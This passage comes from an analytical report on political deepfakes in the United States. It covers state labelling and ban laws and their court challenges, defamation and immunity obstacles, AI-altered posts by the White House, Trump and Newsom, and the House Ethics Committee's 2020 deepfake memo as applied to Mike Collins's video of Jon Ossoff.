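Two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review in Colorado. The NRSC's video of Talarico would have tested the law better than the Kipp video did. It was realistic, and the committee insisted the words were Talarico's own, which would have made it harder to defend as parody. Its label, "AI GENERATED" in small grey letters, would have failed Colorado's requirements on both wording and size. The committee published the video in March, long before a 90-day window would have opened, but Colorado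 forbids displaying an unlabelled deepfake as well as publishing one. That rule may be why the division could pursue a video that the institute had posted in June.

### How state laws differ

*Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a student article in a law review, counted four states with laws on election deepfakes in late 2023. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, counted 20. By autumn 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31, at least 28 of which required some disclosure, according to Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. The laws differ widely in what they forbid and when, and courts have blocked some of them.

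| State | Main rule | When it applies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Prescribed label on deepfakes of candidates | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | In force; first case dismissed as satire |
| Minnesota | Ban on deepfakes meant to injure a candidate | 90 days before a nominating convention or election | In force; appeals panel declined to block it |
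| Montana | Label on negative ads with AI content | 60 days before an election | Judge barred enforcement against one committee and its head |
| New Mexico | Label on AI content about candidates or issues | All year | Under challenge since August |
| California (AB 2839) | Ban on "materially deceptive" election content | 120 days before an election | Struck down in 2025 |

Most of these laws depend on some test of realism. Content usually counts as "materially deceptive" if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. Minnesota's law covers a deepfake "so realistic" that it could fool such a person. These tests exclude cartoons and talking animals, but they leave a lot to the judgement of whoever applies them.

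The laws also differ in the state of mind they require, which may decide a case against an open publisher. Colorado requires that the publisher knew the candidate never said the words or was reckless about whether the candidate did, and a campaign that commissioned the fake cannot plausibly deny knowing. In Minnesota, intent to injure the candidate is enough, which is what an attack ad is meant to do. Laws that require intent to deceive, such as Texas's, are much harder to use against a publisher that has said its deepfake is fake. Montana's law has a similar limit. KPAX's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) describes it as covering content meant to deceive a voter.

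Penalties range from Colorado's $100 minimum to jail. Practice Source's *YouTuber accuses Minnesota AG of submitting court docs containing 'hallucination'* reports that an offender in Minnesota faces up to 90 days in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. A candidate found guilty must also give up the nomination or office and is barred from holding public office again. Of the penalties described here, only this loss of office is aimed specifically at politicians, and a campaign could not treat it as an advertising expense.

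In Michigan, a campaign complied with the state's deepfake law by putting the required disclosure in a second deepfake of an opponent. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, then seeking the Republican nomination for governor, posted an AI-generated ad in which he drove a tractor towards the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground, with the words "Justice is coming". At the end, an AI-generated version of Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general, said that Michigan law required her to disclose that AI had made the whole video and that it depicted events that had not occurred. Hermani (2026), in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*, found in July that AI-generated ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in the state.

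It is hard to call Nesbitt's ad a failure of the law, because a spoken notice clearly told viewers that the events were invented, which is more than the NRSC did. But the label rule did not stop a candidate from showing himself driving at the governor, and legislators who hoped it would expected too much of a disclaimer.

### Why the First Amendment protects false political speech

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law against lying about military honours. The government had used it to prosecute a member of a California water board who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices concluded that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. In their view, government may punish lies in particular settings, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, where the lie causes a legally recognised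 harm. Two more justices agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Stewart and Littau conclude from *Alvarez* that false political speech, including deepfakes, enjoys strong protection.

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts political speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work. One such measure is "counterspeech", or answering false speech with true speech. During California's debate over its 2019 law, the state's newspaper publishers pointed out that The Washington Post and others had quickly debunked a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, appeared drunk. Kipp could also say publicly that she had never refused anyone their change.

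A more basic worry is that politicians write these laws and can use them against their critics. In the Colorado case, Kipp co-sponsored the labelling law, then invoked it against a group campaigning against her tax measure. She was entitled to do so, and an independent hearing officer decided against her, but the episode helps explain why judges are reluctant to let the state decide which political claims are false.

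### California, Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota in court

A federal court applied this scrutiny to California's AB 2839 and ruled the law unconstitutional. Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, had made an AI parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, and Governor Gavin Newsom had called one of Kohls's videos illegal. Kohls challenged the law, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later joined him. As Legal Insurrection's *California's "Deepfake" Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) explained, the law covered all "materially deceptive" election content and allowed any viewer to sue for damages. Anyone who disliked a parody could therefore sue its creator.

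Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He made the block permanent in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. According to The Washington Times (2026), he ruled that the state cannot "preemptively sterilize" political content.

Mendez also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Elon Musk's company X was among the challengers. According to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*, Mendez based the decision on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and not on free speech. Section 230 does not protect the user who made the post, so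 the ruling leaves open what a state may do to a politician who publishes a deepfake.

In January 2026, a federal court in Hawaii reached a similar result on that state's law, in another challenge by The Babylon Bee. *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* (Gryboski, 2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park found the law discriminated by content and by speaker. Speaker discrimination is a particular problem for anyone who wants a stricter rule for named politicians than for everybody else.

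Montana's case involved material closer to what parties publish. Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, ran a political committee that sent out mailers with AI-generated images, and three people or groups complained to the state's campaign regulator. Judge Susan Watters ruled in September 2026 that Montana's AI campaign ad law violated the First Amendment. O'Neil (2026), in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, reported that her order protects only Bartel and his committee, so the state can still enforce the law against others. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, confirms that the order allows the committee to use AI-generated ads in this election.

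Minnesota has so far had more success defending its deepfake law. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, and Kohls sued to stop it in September 2024, according to *Minnesota representative sues attorney general, says deepfake ban violates First Amendment*, published by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents them. Judge Laura Provinzino refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025, reasoning that the law didn't cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. A federal appeals panel also declined to block the law in February 2026, according to a news report reposted as *Minnesota law restricting deepfakes close to elections holds up in federal court* (2026).

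These refusals concerned emergency relief and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. In March, Liberty Justice Center (2026) joined those asking the full appeals court to rehear the case. X also sued over the law, but Provinzino did not accept its argument about how the law would injure it. FindLaw explains that the law exposes users to charges but not the platform. The Minnesota law remains a risk for a candidate who publishes a deepfake, at least until a court decides whether it is constitutional.

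### Would a label survive where a ban does not?

The states' best reply is that a careful law is much narrower than a ban on lying. It covers only realistic fakes of real candidates, published knowingly in a limited period, and it exempts satire. A label also lets viewers see the whole video and tells them one more fact about it, so it is in effect a small amount of compulsory counterspeech. The Supreme Court has accepted compulsory notices in politics before, upholding disclaimers on election ads in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) even as it struck down limits on corporate spending.

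The comparison with sponsor notices is only partly convincing. A "paid for by" notice gives a fact about the speaker without commenting on the message. Colorado requires a publisher to say in its own video that the content "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful", which comes close to admitting deceit. The label must also be as large as the largest text on screen. That rule is open to the objection Mendez made in his 2024 order, that California's required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video and drowned out the joke. On the cashier video, Colorado's label would have had to be as big as the slogan about tax refunds.

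The Montana ruling also weakens the states' case, because the law it concerned required labels. The legislature had limited the law to the 60 days before an election, required an attempt to deceive and exempted satire, and Watters still found it likely unconstitutional. But the law was unusually easy to challenge because it burdened criticism and not praise. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), it required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content, so a flattering fake needed none. Requiring a short, neutral label on every realistic fake of a candidate would have a better chance in court, though none of these rulings has upheld such a requirement on its merits.

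New Mexico has taken the opposite approach. In the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 11 August, the challengers describe a law that applies all year, covers everything from flyers to memes, reaches people who merely repost, and carries fines of up to $20,000. Their description is not neutral. A year-round rule would cover a party that publishes a deepfake eight months before the vote, as the NRSC did, but it is also harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

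Narrowing a law to satisfy judges also gives people who publish deepfakes openly more ways to avoid it. They can publish before the period it covers, cite their own label as proof that they meant no deception, or call the video a joke. In Montana, the regulator, Christopher Gallus, concluded that Bartel's images were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. The institute represents Bartel. Gallus's conclusion and Cowles's ruling suggest that satire exemptions can decide cases. Removing them would make the laws much more vulnerable in court and would threaten genuine satirists.

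### Defamation and the Van Orden letter

A candidate can also sue for defamation, even without a deepfake law. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms somebody's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth and published it anyway.

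This standard is hard to meet. WyoFile reported that two Republican legislators in Wyoming, J.T. Larson and Cody Wylie, sued a political committee over messages stating that they had voted to remove Donald Trump from the presidential ballot. The legislature had held no such vote, but a judge dismissed the case, finding too little evidence that the committee had acted with actual malice.

A deepfake may make this part of the case easier, because whoever commissions one knows that the candidate never spoke the words. A politician who only reposts one, as dela Rosa did in the Philippines, could still deny knowing. Even against the maker, proving knowledge of the fabrication is not enough, because the Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that deliberately altering a quotation amounts to knowing falsity only if it materially changes the meaning. The NRSC's Schumer ad used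 a real sentence of his, so he would struggle to show such a change. Talarico would have a stronger argument about the remarks that the NRSC invented, but its lawyers could reply that he presumably agreed with his own posts.

When the publisher of a deepfake is publicly identified, the plaintiff also doesn't have to prove who was responsible. In Nevada, John Lee, a Republican candidate for Congress, sued his primary opponent and a blogger over audio that he called a deepfake, according to 404 Media's *GOP Candidate Claims Incest Arrangement Audio Is a 'Deepfake'*. He had to prove both that the recording was fake and that the people he sued were responsible for it. He filed one day before the election, too late for a judgment to reach voters in time.

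A claim over the use of a candidate's likeness comes closer to Kipp's complaint about consent. *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*, an overview by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes a patchwork of state laws and lists the right of publicity, a person's control over the use of their identity, among the interests deepfakes affect. Right of publicity claims developed mainly around commercial uses, such as putting a celebrity's face on a product. A claim against political criticism is much less likely to succeed, and courts would again weigh it against the First Amendment.

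Some candidates first respond to a deepfake with a lawyer's letter. On 30 September 2026, attorneys for Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for the US House in Wisconsin, sent a cease-and-desist letter to her Republican opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden. They accused him of a "pattern" of posting misleading AI videos and singled out one he posted on X on 4 August. In it, an AI-generated Cooke says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and to give "every illegal alien free healthcare". Her campaign says she rejects those positions.

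A defamation case over that video would depend partly on how a court read those two remarks. No candidate would announce a plan to profit from corruption, so viewers might well take that remark as mockery. But a politician could support free healthcare for undocumented immigrants, so a false statement about it in her voice could mislead viewers. It is also unclear whether a statute would help her. The Stochastic Parrot's *A Wisconsin Deepfake Fight Where the Only Undisputed Byline Is Grok Imagine's* (2026), an automated comparison of coverage by 32 outlets, found that the outlets differed on how far Wisconsin's law applied.

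Such a letter has no legal force of its own. Walker reported that Van Orden answered it with an AI-generated duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt, yelling "cease and desist". In North Carolina, which has no law against AI in campaign ads, the Democratic challenger Jessica Bichler had sent a similar letter to state senator Michael Lee in August. In September, the opponent of Dan Patrick, the Republican lieutenant governor of Texas, went further and filed a criminal complaint under the state's deepfake law. Patrick's campaign removed its AI ads of her, which a spokesperson had called "obvious parody", though it is not clear that the complaint was the reason.

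## Synthetic media from President Trump, the White House and Governor Newsom

Campaign rules cover little of what officials publish between elections. Donald Trump and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, have both posted synthetic media while in office, on accounts that also carry government business. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 36 posts that used AI on Trump's account at Truth Social, the social network he founded, between his inauguration in January 2025 and 23 October that year. Of these, 21 glorified Trump or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three promoted his policies. At least 14 posts on the White House's X account also used AI.

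Most of the synthetic images and videos were fantasies that showed Trump as the pope, as Superman or as a pilot dumping faeces on protesters. A smaller number falsified real people's words or expressions.

### Schumer, Jeffries and the sombrero

On 29 September 2025, the day before federal funding ran out, Trump met the Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries at the White House. Hours later he posted an altered video of the two men on Truth Social. In it, an imitation of Schumer's voice says that "nobody likes Democrats anymore" and that free healthcare for "illegal aliens" might win the party some votes. Jeffries stands beside him in a cartoon sombrero and moustache while mariachi music plays. Maher wrote in the CNN article *Trump posts racist, AI-generated video of Schumer and Jeffries* that the video "appears to be AI-generated", which suggests it carried no AI label.

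The sombrero makes it obvious that somebody altered the video, but the fake speech has Schumer repeat a claim that Republicans were making in earnest. They said that Democrats were shutting down the government to give undocumented immigrants free healthcare, which Tuquero describes as false. A viewer could laugh at the hat and still think that Schumer had admitted to doing this.

The video had 23 million views, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump posts AI video falsely showing Schumer, Jeffries denigrating Democrats*. By late October it was the most shared AI post of Trump's second term on Truth Social. Jeffries called it "racist and fake" and told Trump to "say it to my face". Trump replied with another clip of Jeffries in a sombrero.

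### The arrest photograph

On 18 January 2026 protesters entered a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where one of the pastors works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Four days later federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had taken part. Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. About half an hour later, the White House account on X posted an altered version of the photograph, with tears running down her face. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reported that the picture had no watermark or other sign of alteration.

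The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) found no earlier copy of the altered version online, so the White House was apparently its original publisher. The tool used to make it is less certain. A Google program that looks for hidden marks left by the company's AI tools first indicated that one of them had altered the picture, but a later test indicated that the picture was authentic. Google could not explain the discrepancy. The comparison with Noem's photograph was enough to prove the alteration, but if a rule covered only AI, the White House could have disputed whether it applied.

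Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, answered critics on X with "The memes will continue." Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. Gizmodo's *Can You Sue the White House Over an AI Deepfake?* reports that in the video, an agent filming her promised that the footage was "not going to be on Twitter". Briefly's *White House uses AI to alter image of arrested anti-ICE protestor* reports that X users attached a note to the White House post linking to the original photograph.

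Levy Armstrong once led the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, so she has some public profile. But she holds no office, and the government that falsely depicted her in tears was also prosecuting her.

### Newsom's replies

Reuters described Newsom, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, as the most notable Democratic user of AI-generated video. In 2025 his official press office began mocking Trump in Trump's own style, for example with a fake *Time* cover of Newsom in a crown. Some other posts used the likenesses of real opponents.

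On 4 September 2025, Newsom's press office posted, without comment, a photograph of Trump with a red, swollen face. Schenk (2025), in *Edited Photo Of Trump With Bloated Face*, traced it to a news photograph from a 2022 golf tournament and found that somebody had digitally enlarged the chin and neck. After the Jeffries video, Newsom's office posted a deepfake of Vice President JD Vance presenting a programme called "A History of Couches". On 10 December, Newsom answered a White House deportation video with an AI-generated video of Trump, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trump aide Stephen Miller in handcuffs, sitting on a kerb and then walking towards a courthouse.

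The couch video is plainly a joke, and no viewer would need a label to see that Vance had not made it. The handcuffs video is closer to one Trump posted in July 2025, in which agents handcuff Barack Obama while Trump smiles. An official who shows his opponents under arrest is threatening them as well as joking, although a governor has much less power than a president to carry out the threat.

The image of Trump with a swollen face is the closest match to the altered arrest photograph. Both are realistic, unlabelled alterations of real news pictures on government accounts, so if one was wrong, the other was too. The swollen face did less harm, since Trump can reply to millions of followers and faced no trial at which the picture might count against him. Newsom's posts are also awkward given that he signed AB 2839, the California law against deceptive election content that Judge Mendez struck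 down. None of them would have broken that law, because they did not concern an election.

### Memes as political speech

Trump's defenders say these posts are obvious jokes. When a reporter asked about the picture of him as pope, Trump said that someone else had made it and asked, "They can't take a joke?" Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said of the video of Trump bombarding protesters that the president was "using satire to make a point". The White House wrote on X, "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes."

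That is a good defence of most of the 36 posts. Politicians have long ridiculed one another, and the public doesn't need protection from a depiction of Trump flying a fighter jet.

Calling the arrest photograph a meme is a poor defence. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, that this looked like an attempt to pass the picture off as a joke. In the same article Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who admires the White House's social media work, said that people who live online recognise such memes instantly, but that their grandparents may not and will ask about the picture "because it looks real". By his account, the method works partly because some viewers cannot tell that the picture isn't real. The tears make Levy Armstrong look frightened only to viewers who think they are real.

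The main objection is that the posts come from official accounts. Hurt and Skeet (2025) argue in *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* that an official account lends institutional credibility to invented material. X gives the White House a grey tick reserved for governments, and Trump uses Truth Social to impose tariffs and threaten military action. Anyone checking a supposed presidential announcement would naturally look at these accounts.

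President Trump has shared AI-generated clips that were not obviously jokes. On 27 September 2025 he posted a fake Fox News segment in which an AI-generated Trump promised every American a card for "medbeds", imaginary beds said to cure all illness. He later deleted it. He also shared an AI-generated news report that Walmart was closing 85% of its Californian stores because of a $22 minimum wage. The Daily Beast pointed out that the state's minimum wage was $16.90.

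An official who publishes fakes can also use the existence of fakes as an excuse. In September 2025, Trump dismissed as AI-generated a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, though an official had already told *Time* that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump added that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

### Election law, ethics rules and propaganda limits

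Election law did not cover these posts because they were not election communications. Section 30124, the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, mainly binds candidates and their agents. Federal rules on "electioneering communications" cover only broadcast, cable and satellite advertisements that name a candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. State deepfake laws protect candidates, and Levy Armstrong was not a candidate. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, protects private people, but only against intimate images.

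Rules on conduct in office also do little to hold a president or governor to account for synthetic media. Conduct codes for legislators do not apply to either office. Federal executive ethics rules forbid employees to use public office for private gain, but they exempt the president and do not specifically address fabricated images.

The Hatch Act of 1939 forbids federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election or engaging in political activity on duty, but it exempts the president and vice president. It covers White House staff only for activity aimed at the success or failure of a party or candidate. The Schumer video, which other White House accounts also posted, might qualify because it included the claim that nobody likes Democrats, but the arrest photograph almost certainly would not.

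Enforcement is even weaker. The Office of Special Counsel investigates Hatch Act violations, but it refers cases against senior White House aides to the president, who decides whether to punish them. In 2019 it recommended that Trump dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, and he kept her.

Congress's annual spending laws also bar agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, applies this ban to self-aggrandisement, purely partisan messages and covert propaganda, in which an agency hides its own role. In 2015 the GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had produced covert propaganda when supporters posted a message written by the agency and their followers could not tell that the agency had written it.

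The White House published the arrest photograph under its own name, so the ban on covert propaganda would not apply, just as section 30124 did not apply to the NRSC's signed video. The ban on partisan messages seems more likely to apply, but the GAO does not normally treat material as purely partisan if it has some connection to official business, and an arrest clearly does. The GAO also cannot fine anyone, and the Justice Department does not accept the GAO's legal opinions as binding.

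California also bars state officials from using public resources for campaigns. Mocking a president who is not on any ballot is hard to describe as campaigning, even if the governor may want to be president himself.

The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025) would have closed part of the gap by requiring federal agencies and officials to label images and video that they make or manipulate with AI and publish through official channels. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on the day Newsom posted his handcuffs video.

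Congress can require a federal department to label synthetic media much more easily than a state can require a YouTuber to, because the First Amendment protects citizens from the government but does not protect agencies from Congress. The White House is right that the Constitution does not forbid its memes, but the Constitution also does not stop Congress from regulating them on government accounts. A rule that bound the president personally would be easier to challenge, on the ground that Congress was interfering with his office.

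According to BillTrack50, the bill exempts minor visual adjustments and personal social media posts. The White House could therefore call adding a few tears a minor adjustment, and Trump could call his Truth Social account personal. The Office of Management and Budget, which answers to the president, would write the guidelines. By mid-2026 the bill had not moved past referral to a House committee.

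### Suing the White House

Levy Armstrong has the strongest remaining legal claim of anyone in these posts. Schumer, Vance and Trump are public officials who would have to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court held in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) that public figures cannot win damages for a parody that nobody could reasonably take as fact. Levy Armstrong's picture, however, looked like a record of a real event. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present at the arrest, called the picture "outrageous defamation".

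Even so, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Gizmodo that she might well lose. The government could claim that the picture was a parody, an argument Goldman called sophistry but thought might succeed. She might struggle to show that the tears damaged her reputation, because people often cry when arrested. A court might also treat her as a public figure, which would require her to prove actual malice, although whoever altered the photograph knew that it was false.

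She would first have to find somebody she could sue. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court gave presidents complete immunity from damages claims over their official acts. *Trump v. United States* (2024) added broad immunity from criminal prosecution, and the majority thought that most of a president's public communications would count as official. The Westfall Act of 1988 protects staff who were doing their jobs, which plainly includes running the White House's X account. The United States takes their place as defendant, and it has not consented to suits for libel.

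One plaintiff, the writer E. Jean Carroll, has overcome these obstacles. In January 2024 a jury awarded her $83.3 million over statements that Trump made about her as president in 2019. But by then the Justice Department had stopped arguing that he made them as part of his job, and the courts had ruled that he raised presidential immunity too late. In future cases, a president's lawyers will probably raise immunity in time.

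Levy Armstrong does not appear to have sued. Her lawyers instead cited the photograph in her criminal case, in a motion against her release conditions, according to Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that he would offer the photograph as evidence of a political prosecution. Another defence lawyer, Ron Kuby, did not expect a dismissal or any "meaningful sanction from a judge". The prosecution was still pending in August 2026, when a co-defendant, the former CNN anchor Don Lemon, sought its dismissal.

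### A platform of his own

Someone who objects to a post on X or Facebook can complain to a company that the publisher does not control. Trump founded Truth Social after Twitter banned him in 2021, and he remains the largest shareholder in its parent company, with about 41.4% held through a trust, according to Barchart. A complaint about the Schumer video would therefore have asked the company to act against its largest shareholder. However, the White House also used X, where users could at least attach a correction.

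It is also unclear whether the account is official or personal. Trump's lawyers could call it official when somebody sues him and personal when a labelling rule applies. In August 2026 The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation sued Trump over a service that sells early access to posts on Truth Social for up to $100,000 a month. Their complaint, CREW's *The Intercept Media Inc. Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (2026), alleges that he often announces government decisions, including military attacks and ceasefires, only on Truth Social.

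The suit concerns who sees the posts first, not whether they are true, but it may help settle whether they are government communications. The plaintiffs have also suggested an unusual remedy, under which the court could order the aides who regularly post for Trump to stop, even if it cannot restrain Trump himself (Trapnell, 2026, *Natalie Harp could be banned from using Trump's social account*). The judge was due to hear the government's motion to dismiss on 19 November.

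### What protest achieved

Protest forced the removal of one post. At 11:44 p.m. on 5 February 2026, Trump's account shared a 62-second video about supposed fraud in the 2020 election. Near the end, it showed Barack and Michelle Obama's smiling faces on the bodies of apes. The scene was plainly racist and apparently AI-generated, but far too crude to count as a deepfake.

The White House first defended the post. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, called it an internet meme based on *The Lion King* and told reporters to "stop the fake outrage". Republicans then criticised it too. Tim Scott, the Senate's only Black Republican, called it the most racist thing he had seen from this White House and asked Trump to take it down. The post was gone by noon on 6 February, and officials said a staff member had posted it by mistake.

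In *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash*, Barrow and Boak (2026) reported that the White House did not answer their questions about how it vets posts or how the public can tell when Trump himself is posting. Trump said that he had not seen the whole video, which is plausible, since the scene came 60 seconds in. He refused to apologise and told reporters, "I didn't make a mistake."

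The protest led to a deletion within about 12 hours, faster than any legal process described so far, but nobody apologized or publicly took responsibility by name. It worked only once the president's own party objected. Democrats had protested just as loudly about the Jeffries video, but the response was a second post with a sombrero, and one Republican senator called the original hilarious. When civil rights lawyers and misinformation researchers protested about the arrest photograph, the response was a promise of more memes.

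The Republicans who objected in February also did so because of racism, not synthetic media. Scott, who was one of them, chairs the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which published its deepfake of James Talarico the following month.

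## Parliamentary conduct codes: the US House warning of 2020 and the Dutch Freedom Party

Members of the US House of Representatives have had a conduct code since 1968, though no legislature's code binds a president or a governor. In January 2020 the committee that enforces the House code warned members that posting a deepfake could break it. On paper, that warning avoids most of the gaps in election law because it applies all year, covers videos posted openly as well as anonymously, and does not require the person depicted to be a candidate.

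### The 2020 memo

Early that month Representative Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, posted a picture of Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani. The two men never met, and the picture was an altered photograph of Obama with the Indian prime minister. Gosar told his critics that nobody had said it wasn't photoshopped. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, noted that the committee's memo came soon after the post.

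The House Ethics Committee's *Intentional Use of Audio-Visual Distortions & Deep Fakes* (2020) went to every member, officer and employee of the House on 28 January, in the names of the committee's Democratic chairman and senior Republican. In it, the committee interpreted an existing rule, the first clause of the Code of Official Conduct (House Rule 23), which requires members to behave at all times in a way that reflects creditably on the House. The committee wrote that manipulated images "intended to mislead the public" can harm public debate and discredit the House, so members who post them may be violating the code.

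The committee defined deepfakes as realistic forgeries generated with AI, which is close to the definition used here. Its warning covers "deep fakes or other audio-visual distortions intended to mislead the public", but it is unclear whether the last five words apply to both items or only to the distortions. If they apply to both, a member can post a deepfake as long as he doesn't intend to mislead the public. The memo's title and its protection of parody support that reading. The committee did not mention AI labels, so a label matters only as evidence of the member's intent.

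Before posting any image, video or audio file, members and their staff must also make "reasonable efforts to consider" whether it is a deepfake or a deliberate distortion. This duty would help against a politician who reposts a stranger's video, as Senator dela Rosa did in the Philippines, because he could no longer excuse himself simply by saying he believed it was real. The duty adds nothing against a campaign that made the video itself.

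The committee held members responsible for what their staff do, but was more cautious about campaigns. A member must take reasonable steps to ensure that a campaign he controls complies with "applicable law", and should make sure its staff know the rules on electronic communications. Most political deepfakes break no law, so a member could argue that he is not responsible for his campaign's video. But Rule 23 itself applies to him "at all times", including when he is running for office.

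*Ethics panel warns House members not to share fake images*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, noted that the committee had never before admonished members about fake images and audio, and that its allowance for satire might make the guidance hard to enforce. Douek, Jurecic and Schulz (2020) called the guidance "a small but noteworthy step" in *Members of the House Are on Notice*.

The memo prescribed no penalties, but the usual ones were available. The committee can issue a reproval, a formal written rebuke, without a House vote. It can recommend heavier sanctions, but the House must vote on them. The House Ethics Committee's *Committee Counsel’s Memorandum Regarding Sanctions Hearing* (2026) sets out the scale: a reprimand for serious violations, censure for more serious ones, expulsion for the most serious, and a fine where the member probably acted for financial gain. A censured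 member keeps his seat but must listen in the chamber as the Speaker reads out the rebuke. Expulsion requires a two-thirds vote of the House.

### Six years without a case

That document, which the committee's lawyers wrote for an unrelated case in April 2026, lists publicly disclosed misconduct matters in the House since 1789. Of the 302 entries, 36 are from 2020 or later. They concern campaign money, gifts, share trading, sexual misconduct and some offensive or disruptive behaviour. The committee did not apply its deepfake memo in any of them.

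The list covers only public matters, and the committee does much of its work in confidence, so it may have raised the subject privately. But a private conversation with one member would do little to deter the others.

An early opportunity to apply the warning came in August 2020, when Steve Scalise, then the second most senior Republican in the House and now the majority leader, posted a video of Joe Biden being interviewed by Ady Barkan, an activist who spoke through a computer voice because of a neurological disease. Somebody had inserted words in Barkan's voice that made Biden seem to agree to take money from the police. Twitter labelled the video as manipulated and Scalise removed it. *GOP’s Steve Scalise could be in ethics trouble* (2020), on the left-wing news site AlterNet, predicted an investigation, but no such case is on the committee's list.

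One reason is that the committee has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and generally acts only when both sides agree. This protects members from partisan prosecutions, but it also means that punishing a Republican for an attack on a Democrat requires Republican votes. The committee accepts a complaint from outside the House only if a member certifies that it was made in good faith. Members of the public can instead write to the Office of Congressional Conduct, a separate body that reviews allegations and refers them to the committee but cannot punish anyone.

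### Mike Collins's video of Jon Ossoff

Collins was a member of the House while he ran for the Senate in Georgia, so the memo applied to him when his campaign published its deepfake of Ossoff in November 2025. The campaign animated Ossoff's official Senate portrait and gave it an AI version of his voice, according to AJC's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). The fake Ossoff refers to a real vote when he announces that he has just voted to keep the government shut down. The campaign wrote the rest, including his remark that he doesn't think people on federal food aid come to his fundraisers in New York or California, "so who cares?"

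The video had a small AI label, which viewers on a phone could see only by opening the video in full screen and tapping again to clear the caption covering it. A friend of the AJC's columnist called her, incredulous at what Ossoff was saying. The columnist herself found the words so exaggerated that it was hard to tell whether the video was authentic.

That exaggeration is Collins's best defence. No senator would say such things about hungry people, and the committee accepts that members have a First Amendment right to parody. But the video used a realistic face and voice, opened with a true statement about a recent vote, and hid its label behind a caption. Someone who wanted viewers to get the joke would have had no reason to hide the label. The video seems to be at least an arguable breach of the memo, unlike the NRSC's Talarico video, which was not even an arguable breach of federal election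 law.

Collins's campaign did not discuss the memo. According to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown*, it pointed instead to the NRSC, which had released its Schumer ad a month earlier. AJC's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025) reports that the campaign promised to keep using "all methods permissible under the law". That is a lower standard than the House code, which Collins had accepted as a member and which also covers much legal conduct.

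Georgia law did not stop Collins either. Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, Republican state representatives who had endorsed him, had twice got a deepfake bill through the state House, but it died in the state Senate. The bill would have required clear disclosure of AI content and banned AI videos in the 60 days before an election. Collins published his video a year before the general election, so only the disclosure rule might have helped Ossoff.

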